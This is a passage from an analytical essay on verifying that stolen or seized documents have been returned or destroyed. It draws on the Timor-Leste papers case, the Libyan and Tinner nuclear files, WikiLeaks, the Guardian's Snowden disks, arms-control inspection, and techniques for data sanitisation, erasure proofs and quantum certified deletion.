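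Refusing to pay can also lead to a leak that hurts the students and patients whose records were stolen, who had no say in the decision. Gerald Beuchelt, security chief at the software company Acronis, told Cyber Daily that a company may owe it to these people to do what it can to keep their data private, though he would still avoid negotiating where possible.

The FBI's argument against paying is stronger as a case for a general rule than as advice to one victim. A single refusal barely affects a gang's income, but a gang that expected every victim to refuse would have little reason to attack. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Such a ban would deter gangs only if they believed victims would comply, and some victims might pay secretly, which would make it even harder to count how often gangs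 break their promises.

### From gangs to governments

Like BlackCat and Icarus, B's foreign minister may not control every copy of A's radar file, and people may steal from the archive. If A pays well for the return of one file, it may also encourage B to steal another.

A can make the same calculation. The minister's promise somewhat lowers the risk, so A might make a concession in return for it and still move its most exposed radar stations.

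Reputation works differently for governments. A gang may sell hundreds of promises a year, and negotiators can compare the results, whereas B might make one such promise in a decade. But a gang can close and reopen under a new name, while B will still be A's neighbour next year and could lose trade and fishing rights if it breaks its promise.

The largest difference is what the holder wants. Most extortionists want stolen files only for the money, so a gang that breaks its promise often does so by publishing the data or sending another demand, and the victim finds out. B wants the scans because they show where the gaps in the radar are. If a year passes after payment without a leak or a new demand, the victim has at least weak evidence that the gang has nothing left to sell. A can infer much less from B's silence, because B's navy would be just as quiet if it were still using the scans.

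## How states have handled seized and secret documents

A government with a secret copy can stay silent about it, so most evidence of how states handle seized and secret documents comes from courts, parliaments and inspectors. The fullest public record concerns papers that Australia seized in 2013 from a lawyer for Timor-Leste, its much smaller neighbour.

### The search in Canberra

In 2004 Australia and Timor-Leste were negotiating over the oil and gas beneath the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste later accused the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) of bugging its cabinet offices during the talks, and asked arbitrators in The Hague to declare a 2006 treaty between the two countries invalid. Timor-Leste's lawyer in Canberra, Bernard Collaery, also represented a former ASIS officer, known publicly as Witness K, who supported the accusation.

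On 3 December 2013, two days before the arbitrators' first procedural meeting, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) searched Collaery's office, just after he had arrived in The Hague. In *National security, legal professional privilege, and the Bar Rules*, Collaery (2015) said that fifteen or more officers came and went all day with black boxes and refused to give the one employee present a copy of the warrant. But according to The New Daily's *Lawyer raided over East Timor spying case* (2013), he had the evidence with him and thought the raid would do little to hinder the case.

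Timor-Leste's main loss was therefore secrecy, because Australia, its opponent in the arbitration, now had the papers. Timor-Leste believed that most of them concerned its legal strategy, including its lawyers' assessments of its position and their instructions to geological and maritime experts.

DLA Piper (2013), a law firm acting for Timor-Leste, demanded that Australia return the original documents and provide a complete list of them by 12 December. Five days after the deadline, Timor-Leste sued in the International Court of Justice. It wanted Australia to return everything, destroy every copy "beyond recovery", and make sure that anyone it had given a copy destroyed it too.

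The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014) records that Timor-Leste asked the Court to hold the papers Australia had seized under seal while the case was pending. Timor-Leste also requested a list of every copy Australia had made and a list of everything Australia had disclosed and to whom. The lists would have given Timor-Leste specific claims to check.

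### Four promises in seven weeks

George Brandis, Australia's Attorney-General, had approved the search. On 4 December he promised parliament that the material ASIO had taken would not reach the people conducting the arbitration for Australia. On 19 December he promised the arbitrators in writing that no part of the government would use it for any purpose related to the arbitration, and that he wouldn't try to find out what it contained.

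Four days later, after the Court's president had asked Australia to do nothing that might prejudice the case, Brandis extended these limits to the Court's proceedings. He also directed ASIO to keep the material sealed and unread until the hearings ended on 22 January.

When the hearings opened, Timor-Leste objected that these promises didn't bind Australia internationally and didn't cover future negotiations over the maritime boundary. The next day, 21 January 2014, Brandis gave the Court a broader promise. *Written undertaking by Senator the Hon George Brandis QC* barred every part of the government from receiving the material for any purpose relating to the Timor Sea's resources, the related negotiations, the arbitration or the court case. This would last until final judgment, unless the Court ordered otherwise. But the government could still use the material for "national security purposes",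 including prosecutions. If Brandis found he needed to know its contents, he would tell the Court first.

Timor-Leste thus obtained better terms by identifying what each promise left out.

Australia's Solicitor-General told the Court that ASIO hadn't inspected any of the documents. Timor-Leste pointed out that Australia had admitted that officers looked briefly at some of the papers during the search.

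### Why the Court ordered a seal

On 3 March 2014 the Court presumed that Australia would keep its word in good faith, but it still imposed three orders. Two orders, each passed by twelve votes to four, required Australia to keep the documents and any copies sealed until the Court decided otherwise, and to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage while the case lasted. The third, passed by fifteen votes to one, forbade Australia to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

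The Court could presume that Australia would keep its promise in good faith and still order the papers sealed, because Australia had promised to keep them sealed only until the Court ruled on the request for interim protection. After that, officials could open them for national security purposes without breaking the undertaking. What they read "could reach third parties", as the Court put it, and a later judgment might not be able to repair the damage.

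Suppose Australia was certain to keep its promise, but there was a 20 per cent chance that a security matter would require ten officials to read the papers before final judgment. If each official independently had a 1 per cent chance of accidentally revealing something to a colleague working on the Timor Sea, the chance of a leak would be about 2 per cent (0.2 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)). If a leak would mean a loss of 1,000 for Timor-Leste, its expected loss would be about 19 even though Australia had kept its promise. Sealing the papers would be worthwhile if Australia's loss from the delay was smaller than that.

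The Court concluded that the undertaking made "a significant contribution" to reducing the risk but didn't remove it entirely. The Court didn't quantify the risk.

### The case for relying on the promise

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Keith* (2014), Keith argued that Australia's last undertaking did remove the risk. He noted that Timor-Leste had asked for wider protection and received it, and that it identified no remaining gap in its written comments of 27 January. The Solicitor-General had told the Court that Timor Sea matters fell outside the national security exception, so officials couldn't use the exception to send the papers to Australia's negotiators. Keith had no doubt that the undertaking bound Australia under international law.

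Judge Greenwood also thought that a binding promise from a state presumed to act in good faith left no real and imminent risk. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, he urged caution because interim orders restrict a state before judges have established either side's rights. He was concerned that the majority hadn't taken account of Australia's possible rights to prosecute crimes and protect its officials. Judge Donoghue, who likewise voted against the seal, saw only a remote possibility that the contents would reach anyone working on the disputes with Timor-Leste.

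The seal seems the better choice, because the undertaking limited who could receive the information without keeping everyone from reading it, and Australia could ask the Court for permission to open the papers if something urgent came up. The dissenters do make a good case on the wording of the undertaking, and a court might reasonably regard a 2 per cent risk as too small to justify an order. The balance would also be different if Australia had shown that it needed the papers immediately to protect one of its agents.

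Judge Cançado Trindade voted for the seal but thought the Court should have taken the papers to The Hague. He didn't want judges to rely on a promise from the state that had seized the papers. The order made a breach more serious, but it didn't make one much easier to detect, because it left the sealed papers with Australia and required neither of the lists that Timor-Leste had requested.

### The papers go back

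In September 2014 the two governments asked the Court to postpone its hearings so they could try to settle. LSJ, a legal journal in New South Wales, pointed out that any settlement would end both the Court's order and Australia's undertakings. Timor-Leste would therefore have to negotiate any further protection as part of the settlement.

Australia announced on 25 March 2015 that it wished to return the papers, and said this affirmed its commitment to peaceful settlement. The Government of Timor-Leste's *Timor Leste appreciates Australian change of position* (2015) welcomed the decision, but remarked that Australia had spent 16 months vigorously defending its right to keep them. ASIO wasn't allowed to open the sealed papers and so couldn't use them, which may have made them easier to give up.

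In its order of 22 April 2015 in *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data*, the International Court of Justice unanimously authorised Australia to return the seized papers "still sealed", with any copies, under the supervision of a representative of Timor-Leste. The Court reasoned that the agreement to return the documents and data necessarily included any copies. A state relying on a minister's promise can't count on such a generous reading if only the other side interprets it.

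The handover took place at Collaery's premises on 12 May, with Timor-Leste's ambassador present, according to the Office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2016). Three days later the two governments confirmed the return of the documents and data in a joint letter. The International Court of Justice described this letter in its closing order of 11 June without mentioning copies. The Court had dealt with copies in its April order, but the June order leaves it unclear whether Australia had made any.

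Even intact seals couldn't show whether anyone had photographed the papers before they were sealed. Brandis didn't direct ASIO to seal them until 20 days after the search, so Timor-Leste had only Australia's word for what happened to them during that time.

Vivienne Thom, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, oversaw Australia's intelligence agencies. Keane (2015), in *Brandis won't let IGIS speak for herself*, reports that when Senator Nick Xenophon asked her whether she had checked that the papers went back unexamined, Brandis stopped her from answering and took the question himself.

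Xenophon asked again in 2016, after Thom had left. Her successor replied that Thom had inspected the warrant documents and that ASIO had briefed her on how it managed the seized material. He or she did not mention anyone examining the seals. The briefing was still ASIO's own account of its conduct, even though an independent official passed it on.

Timor-Leste treated Australia's return of the documents as implicit recognition that Australia had violated its rights, and withdrew its case. The Australian Government's *Timor-Leste* (2015) replied that Australia had returned them in good faith and without acknowledging any violation. A government may find it easier to return material if it doesn't have to admit that taking it was wrong.

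The Court's orders lapsed when it removed the case from its list on 11 June. The Office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2015) gave the Attorney-General's Department's view that Australia had complied with the order not to interfere with the lawyers' communications, and that it was no longer in force. Brandis's undertaking to the Court was also tied to the case.

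Timor-Leste was then resuming the arbitration, so anything an Australian official had learned from the papers could have become useful again. Brandis's earlier promise to the arbitrators may still have offered some protection in the arbitration, but it didn't cover future boundary negotiations. Timor-Leste had recovered the papers without a lasting public promise that nobody would use their contents.

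The two countries signed a new maritime boundary treaty in March 2018. Later that year it emerged that Australian prosecutors had charged Collaery and Witness K with conspiring to disclose secret information about ASIS. Witness K pleaded guilty, and the government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022. Neither the treaty nor the charges prove that anyone had opened the papers, but the treaty probably wouldn't show it if an Australian negotiator had read them.

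### Libya's weapon designs

The United States had a clearer interest than ASIO in keeping Libya's nuclear weapons papers closed. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he was giving up his nuclear weapons programme. Libya had bought equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The network also supplied designs for a nuclear warhead, apparently based on a Chinese weapon from the 1960s. Some of the papers reportedly came in a shopping bag from a tailor in Islamabad.

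In January 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, sealed the designs. The Americans flew them to the United States, where they stayed under the agency's seal.

The United States was a sensible custodian because it already had much better weapons and could gain little from an old Chinese design. It also wanted to keep the design away from other countries. The IAEA employs people from many states without nuclear weapons, so storing the papers at its headquarters could have exposed them to people who could have learned more from them.

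Libya also gave up its centrifuges, the machines used to enrich uranium, and the United States shipped them to Tennessee. But the people who sold Libya the weapon designs could have kept copies. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the sellers' network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which made it easier to spread.

The A. Q. Khan network had already passed some of its technical information to Iran. In 2005 Iran showed inspectors a document from the network on casting and machining uranium metal into hemispheres, which can be used in a bomb core. Even if Libya handed over every page it had, that would not have ended the trade in weapon information.

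### The Tinner files

Investigators in Switzerland seized files containing electronic weapon designs from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, three engineers suspected of working for Khan. The seized material totaled about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. According to the American nuclear analyst David Albright, it included designs for a warhead more compact than the one in Libya's papers.

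On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly decided to destroy the material, and officials did so under IAEA supervision by the end of February 2008. President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction that May. The official reason was that the files contained detailed plans for nuclear weapons, which could have reached terrorists or another state. He also cited Switzerland's obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

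*The New York Times* reported a further reason that August. Its sources said the Tinners had been secretly helping the CIA, which had paid them as much as $10 million, and that American officials had urged the Swiss to destroy the files partly to hide the relationship. The Swiss government didn't give hiding the relationship as its reason. Urs Tinner later said on Swiss television that he had worked with the CIA.

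Both explanations could be true. Weapon designs can only have been a small part of the 900,000 files, so officials could have destroyed those and kept the rest as evidence. In January 2009 a parliamentary oversight delegation criticised destroying the whole collection as disproportionate. The decision to destroy everything makes the report about the CIA more plausible but doesn't prove it, because officials might have feared that sorting the files would expose the designs to more people or that they would miss some.

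By early 2009 the Swiss government had learned that the federal prosecutors' archive still held copies of some of the material it had set out to destroy. The Swiss had done well on most of the conditions for a credible promise, since they wanted the designs gone, controlled the buildings and had brought in international supervisors. But an investigation is likely to produce working copies in other offices, and the people supervising the destruction may never see them.

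The surviving files led to another dispute. The government wanted to destroy the most dangerous pages for security reasons, but Andreas Müller, the magistrate investigating the Tinners, wanted to use the files as evidence. In 2009 officials replaced the sensitive passages so that investigators could use the rest. The Tinners were convicted in 2012, and officials destroyed the sensitive material under supervision in 2013.

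Replacing the passages helped protect the designs while keeping some of the evidence. A court could treat A's radar file similarly, removing the station locations but keeping the pages that show how B obtained it. But the method takes time, and someone has to read the secret to decide what to remove. It also couldn't protect the designs in any copies that Khan's other associates had kept.

### Demands on publishers

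Unlike Libya and Switzerland, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents online, had not agreed to give up or destroy its material. In July 2010 it released about 77,000 American military reports from Afghanistan and said it was holding back about 15,000 more. On 5 August the Pentagon's spokesman, Geoff Morrell, demanded that WikiLeaks return every version of the documents and permanently delete them from its website, computers and records.

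The Pentagon already had the originals, so "return" added little to the demand for deletion. Even full compliance wouldn't have removed the published reports from the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. WikiLeaks could still have protected people named in the unpublished reports, but in October it published almost 400,000 more reports, this time from Iraq.

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, made a similar demand about diplomatic cables on 27 November. WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, had asked the Americans to identify people whom publication might endanger. Koh refused to negotiate over the release of material that he said WikiLeaks held illegally. Several newspapers already had the cables, and a promise from Assange would not have bound their editors. The newspapers began publishing stories about the cables the next day.

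In September 2011 the entire collection of about 251,000 cables became public without redactions. A book by two *Guardian* journalists had printed the passphrase to an encrypted file of the cables that was already circulating online. The journalists said they had understood the passphrase to be temporary. WikiLeaks then published the full set itself, and WikiLeaks and the newspaper blamed each other.

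The British government had more success with *The Guardian* in 2013, at least with the equipment in its London office. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, had given journalists a large collection of secret files, including many from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. British officials threatened legal action unless the newspaper returned or destroyed its copy. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, told them that other copies existed in the United States and Brazil. He refused to hand over the London copy but agreed to destroy it, because he feared that a court might otherwise stop the newspaper's reporting.

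On 20 July 2013, *Guardian* staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy parts of computers that had held Edward Snowden's files, while two GCHQ technicians watched. This was much better evidence of destruction than a shred log, because the technicians could see which parts held memory and what happened to them. But the newspaper continued its reporting from New York, and its editor, Alan Rusbridger, considered the exercise pointless symbolism.

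He may have been too dismissive. Officials had argued that foreign spies could steal the files from the newspaper's office, and destroying the London copy removed that risk. But Britain gained little if spies could steal the same files just as easily from another copy, such as the one in Brazil.

Less than a month later, police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, the partner of Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who had received files from Snowden. The government said the encrypted material Miranda was carrying contained about 58,000 British intelligence documents. Rusbridger had told officials about the other copies and promised to destroy only the one in London, so he hadn't deceived anyone.

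### What came to light

| Case | Who had copies | What the holder promised | Who watched | What came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste's papers | Australia held the seized set; Collaery said he had the evidence with him | To withhold them from officials dealing with the Timor Sea, then to return them | Timor-Leste's ambassador, at the handover | No publicly confirmed retained copy |
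| Libya's designs | Libya and probably its suppliers | To give up its weapons programme | The IAEA and the United States | Electronic weapon designs in the Tinner files |
| The Tinner files | Swiss authorities and possibly Khan's associates | To destroy the files | The IAEA | Copies in the prosecutors' archive |
| WikiLeaks' files | WikiLeaks, newspapers and people who downloaded them | Nothing | Nobody | The full, unredacted cables in 2011 |
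| *The Guardian*'s disks | The newspaper and journalists abroad | To destroy the London copy | Two GCHQ technicians | Continued reporting and the files Miranda carried |

Australia seems to have the cleanest record in the table, but nobody outside its government is known to have searched for copies. Switzerland's record looks worse because the Swiss discovered their mistake in their own archive and disclosed it. If B ever reports a forgotten scan, A will learn that B is still looking for copies and is willing to report them.

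## What can be verified about destruction

When Switzerland destroyed the Tinner files, the international supervisors could truthfully report that the files in front of them had been destroyed, but copies survived in the prosecutors' archive. Supervising the destruction of one set didn't show whether other copies existed, which is what anyone worried about the weapon designs wanted to know.

The claim that a file was destroyed and the claim that no copy remains need different kinds of support. If B burns A's radar file in a courtyard, A's ambassador can check the page numbers beforehand and stir the ashes afterward. The claim that no copy remains is a *universal negative*, a statement that something exists nowhere. It covers every drawer and memory card, inside B or outside it. Finding a single scan would disprove it, but even after searching a thousand desks, A couldn't rule out a copy somewhere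 else.

Searches can change the probability that B kept a copy. Suppose A puts that probability at 50 per cent, and each search has a 20 per cent chance of finding a copy if one exists. One search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 44 per cent, and ten independent searches that find nothing lower it to about 10 per cent. If each search has only a 1 per cent chance of finding an existing copy, ten that find nothing leave the probability above 47 per cent.

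Iraq secretly destroyed banned weapons in the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War, although the United Nations had required international supervision. The lack of witnesses made it harder for Iraq to support its claim that the weapons were gone. Inspectors later dug up bomb fragments but couldn't show that the fragments accounted for every missing bomb. A holder who wants the owner to believe that material has been destroyed should wait for a witness before destroying it, even if that means keeping it for another week.

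### What inspectors can do with missiles

Arms control inspectors start with a *declaration*, in which each state lists what it has and where. This is only the state's word, but it gives inspectors something to check. If B declares three sets of scans and A finds a fourth, B can't easily claim the omission was an oversight.

The next step is counting. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, allowed routine and short-notice inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspectors also stayed around the clock at certain facilities, where they could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. They could ignore a car, because a missile wouldn't fit in it. But a memory card holding the radar file would fit in a wallet, so inspectors looking for it would have to search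 everyone who left the building.

Inspectors can also *tag* the objects they count. If every permitted missile carries a tag that is hard to copy, any untagged missile is a violation, and inspectors who find one don't have to count the rest. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag made of clear resin containing tiny reflective flakes. The flakes settle at random, so each tag reflects light in its own pattern. A could put such a tag on a folder or a hard disk, but B could copy the contents without the tag. A *hash*, a short number that a computer calculates from a file's contents, doesn't help, because every exact copy has the same hash.

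The last step is *witnessed elimination*. Under START I, inspectors watched crews destroy mobile missiles. Crews blew up or dug out missile silos and left the remains exposed for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could photograph them. The Americans cut up B-52 bombers with a large guillotine and left the pieces in the Arizona desert, also for satellites to photograph.

A can watch B destroy a hard disk just as well as a bomber, but it learns much less about what B can still do. Replacing a bomber takes a factory and a good deal of time, while B can replace the contents of a disk in minutes if it has another copy.

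Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that uranium can't be copied. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's records with the uranium on hand and found no sign that any was missing. South Africa had also destroyed the weapon designs before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors couldn't do a similar calculation for the designs, because copying a document doesn't use up the original.

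*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure by the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements. There could still be failures that nobody has discovered. An earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The stronger system that replaced it also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies about suspect sites. A retained copy of sensitive material would be harder to detect, because it doesn't need the buildings, equipment and staff that a secret weapons programme needs for years.

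### Testing a warhead without seeing it

A state dismantling a warhead has to convince inspectors that it isn't dismantling a dummy. They could measure the object's radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows the inspectors only a yes or a no, usually as a green or red light.

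From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices. One test checked whether a closed container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together and tried out their methods in a mock dismantlement, using radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon. Building it together helped address the warhead owner's worry that the device records too much and the inspectors' worry that the owner has rigged it to give a false pass.

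Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), in which the equipment never records the secret. The inspectors fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would add counts of 300, 700 and 450 to three of them. Before the test, the owner secretly loads those detectors with counts of 700, 300 and 550. If the object is genuine, every detector then reads about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design. A dummy that let through 400, 400 and 450 neutrons would produce totals of 1,100, 700 and 1,000.

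The owner could try to load the detectors to suit the dummy. To guard against this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they already trust, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. An owner who has matched one set to a dummy has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection, and about a 3 per cent chance of doing so five times in a row.

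Before B destroys a disk containing a file copied from A, A could use a simple information barrier to check that the file is real. This device would compare the file's hash with that of A's original and show only whether they match, so A would not see what else was on the disk. The device could not detect whether B had other copies.

### When an inspection reveals too much

A would have to search B's computers to look for other copies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that two requirements of such inspections often conflict. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. If catching cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states can't make a deal.

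In their model, if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The state that might arm could allow enough monitoring for the other to be sure of detecting any cheating, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

This result assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is plausible for a missile factory but not for a scan. Even if A could enter every building in B, it might miss a memory card in an officer's garden. A and B may therefore fail to reach an agreement even if B has no other secrets to protect.

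Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was then trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

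Others have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, relying on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found much evidence against it and none for it. They also disagree with scholars who say that inspections couldn't have proved that Iraq had no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible facility would have satisfied the United States and cost far less than the war. They may be right about weapons, which need facilities that inspectors can watch.

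The radar scans are most likely to be held by B's intelligence service. To find them there, A's inspectors would have to look through lists of B's agents and files that B had stolen from other countries. A could promise not to use any of this, but B would then be relying on the same sort of promise that its own minister made to A.

An honest B would therefore probably refuse the search too. If an honest B would refuse nine times in ten and a dishonest B would always refuse, a refusal raises the chance that B has a copy from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

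Experts from a neutral state could ease the conflict by searching the computers and telling A only whether they had found the scans. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust the experts. A might fear that the experts would hide a discovery to avoid offending B, and B might fear that A had recruited one of them, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

Another way is to narrow the test. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors should be able to visit any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. American negotiators proposed monitoring one Soviet factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned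 type without revealing the details of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the sensor would detect enough of them.

A could propose a program that calculates the hash of every file on B's computers, compares the results with hashes of the missing pages and reports only matches, so B would reveal very little. But changing a single pixel in a scan changes its hash, so the program would miss altered copies, as well as encrypted or printed ones.

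Suppose a full search would find a retained copy with probability 0.3 but expose secrets worth 40 to B, while the hash test would find one with probability 0.05 and expose secrets worth 2. If the agreement is worth 12 to B, B will accept only the hash test. Its 0.05 chance of detection is below the 0.15 needed in the earlier example, but it could be enough if A also moved some of its radar stations.

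### Wiping and destroying the medium

Even if B is willing to destroy the copies it admits to having, it has to use a method that works. The public draft of the American government's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three levels of treatment. To *clear* a device, the user overwrites all the storage reachable through its normal interface. To *purge* it, the user applies a stronger method, often a special command built into the device, so that even an advanced laboratory can't recover the data. To *destroy* it, the user also makes sure that nobody can store data on it again, for example by melting or burning it.

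Overwriting can miss data because many modern drives have more storage than the user can see. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes but makes only 900 available, and old data may remain in the rest. A built-in command can reach the hidden areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a hard drive repeatedly, sometimes as many as 39 times, because it achieves little.

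Physical damage doesn't prove that data is gone either, since someone with laboratory equipment may be able to read parts of a drive with a bullet hole through it. Because data is now packed so densely, the draft recommends against relying on shredding or pulverising except for the least sensitive material. A should therefore ask B to burn or melt the drive, and could reasonably supply the furnace.

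The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) for organisations that want to get rid of their own data. The final version refers readers to outside standards for most of the technical details. The draft assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is, and treats finding it as out of scope. That is reasonable for a hospital retiring its old computers, but it leaves out A's main problem, because melting one drive does not destroy pages that B copied to another beforehand.

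### Destroying the key

If B has stored the scans only in encrypted form, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key, a method the guidelines call *cryptographic erase*. This usually takes a fraction of a second, even on a large drive.

The method helps when there are many copies. If B's backup system has stored twenty encrypted copies of the scans in places nobody remembers, B can make them all useless at once by destroying the only key, without having to find them. But B must find every copy of the key, which may be only 256 bits long, short enough for a clerk to write on a card as 64 letters and digits.

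Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data was on the device before encryption was turned on. They also warn about keys backed up elsewhere. Even if the key is gone, the encrypted data remains, so its secrecy depends on nobody finding a weakness in the encryption later.

A can avoid some of these problems if it plans ahead. It could lend B an encrypted file and keep the only key in a sealed device that displays one page at a time. When the loan ended, A would take back the device and destroy the key itself. But destroying the key would not protect any pages that B's officers had already photographed or otherwise copied in readable form.

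### Proofs of secure erasure

Computer scientists have found a way for a small device to prove that it has erased its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, as a way to remove malicious software from devices such as remote sensors. They filled the device's whole memory with other data, which left no room for the malicious software, so they didn't have to look for it.

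Suppose B has stored part of A's file on a device with exactly 1,000 bits of writable memory. A sends the device 1,000 random bits, and the device writes them over everything in its memory. Once all the bits have arrived, the device sends them back. If A receives the same 1,000 bits, the device must have had room for all of them.

Suppose B tries to keep 20 bits of the old contents, enough to mark one square on a chart divided into a million. That leaves only 980 bits of memory for A's sequence. Random data has no patterns, so B can't compress the sequence and has to guess the 20 bits it couldn't store. Its chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). Each further bit B tries to keep halves its chance of passing, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

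The proof depends on A knowing the size of the memory. If the device really has 1,020 bits, B can keep its 20 bits and pass every time. The proof could fail in the same way with a drive like the one in the draft guidelines, which has 124 gigabytes that the user can't see, if B had modified the drive to use that space.

The device also mustn't get outside help. Otherwise, B could have it forward A's sequence to a laptop in the next room and then send the laptop's copy back to A. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with A during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that don't need this assumption. In these protocols, A times the device's answers to rapid rounds of questions. If the device has to relay the questions to a distant helper, its answers arrive late.

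Such tests are practical for small devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tried seven protocols on three low-cost microcontrollers, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, and found that a slow device might need several seconds. The newer protocols provide less certainty about how much of the memory has been erased. In one example, a device that has erased less than 90 per cent of an 8-kilobyte memory has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing 71 timed exchanges. Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that these protocols are designed to remove malicious software and may not stop a forensic laboratory from recovering old data.

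Even a perfect test covers only one device at one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure as requiring a step at which the device's entire writable memory matches the data held by the party checking the device. B could copy the scans to another card before the test and still pass without cheating.

### Quantum certified deletion

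Unlike an ordinary file, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this property in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) to design a message whose recipients can prove they have given up the chance to read it.

The method can use single particles of light, called photons. A can encode a bit in a photon in either of two ways, "straight" or "diagonal". Measuring a photon the right way reveals the bit, but measuring it the wrong way gives a random result and destroys the original information. The procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows:

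1. A prepares a long series of photons, choosing a random bit and a random encoding for each.
2. A scrambles its message using the bits in the straight photons. It sends B the scrambled message and all the photons, but doesn't reveal which photons are straight.
3. To delete the message, B measures every photon the diagonal way and sends A the results. This destroys the bits in the straight photons, which B would have needed to unscramble the message.
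4. A checks B's results against the bits it put in the diagonal photons.

Suppose B cheats by measuring the photons the straight way, so that it can read the message if it ever learns which ones were straight. Its results for the diagonal photons will be random, so with 20 of them it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. If B passes the check, it can't read the message even if it later obtains A's key.

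The method works only if B has not unscrambled the message before deleting it. Once B has used the key to read the text, it can write the text down, and measuring the photons does not erase those notes. The method also can't be applied to scans B already has, because they are ordinary files.

Quantum certified deletion would suit sealing a secret better than returning a stolen file. A could give B an encrypted secret, and B would get the key only if A broke some other agreement. If A kept that agreement, B could prove that it had given up its chance to read the secret. But B would have to preserve the quantum states of the photons carrying the encrypted secret for the whole period, which is extremely difficult over months or years.

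### What a certificate adds

In everyday business, the usual proof of deletion is a certificate, a signed statement that someone has destroyed certain material. The certificate is good evidence that the signer made this claim, but whether it is evidence of destruction depends on what the signer saw and whether a dishonest signer could have produced the same document.

B's archivist could sign a certificate of destruction whether or not the scans were gone, and deletion software often has a similar weakness. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo (2014) observe in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* that existing deletion programs report only success or failure, so users have to trust a report they can't easily check.

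B's answers in a proof of erasure or a quantum deletion are themselves evidence, provided the assumptions about the device hold, because B could hardly produce the right ones without overwriting the memory or measuring the photons.

A paper certificate can still be useful if it contains claims that A can check, such as the serial number of each drive, the hash of the file on it, the method of destruction and the name of anyone who watched. It should also describe where B looked for other copies. The sample form in the 2014 edition of the American guidelines has a field for whether anyone had backed up the data, and "unknown" is one of the options. An honest "unknown" would be more useful to A than a confident statement that no copies exist, because A would know to take precautions.

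A certificate of destruction can increase the penalty for a party that kept a scan if the scan turns up later, because the official who signed the certificate may be held responsible. It doesn't help the other party find the scan.

### Evidence that turns up later

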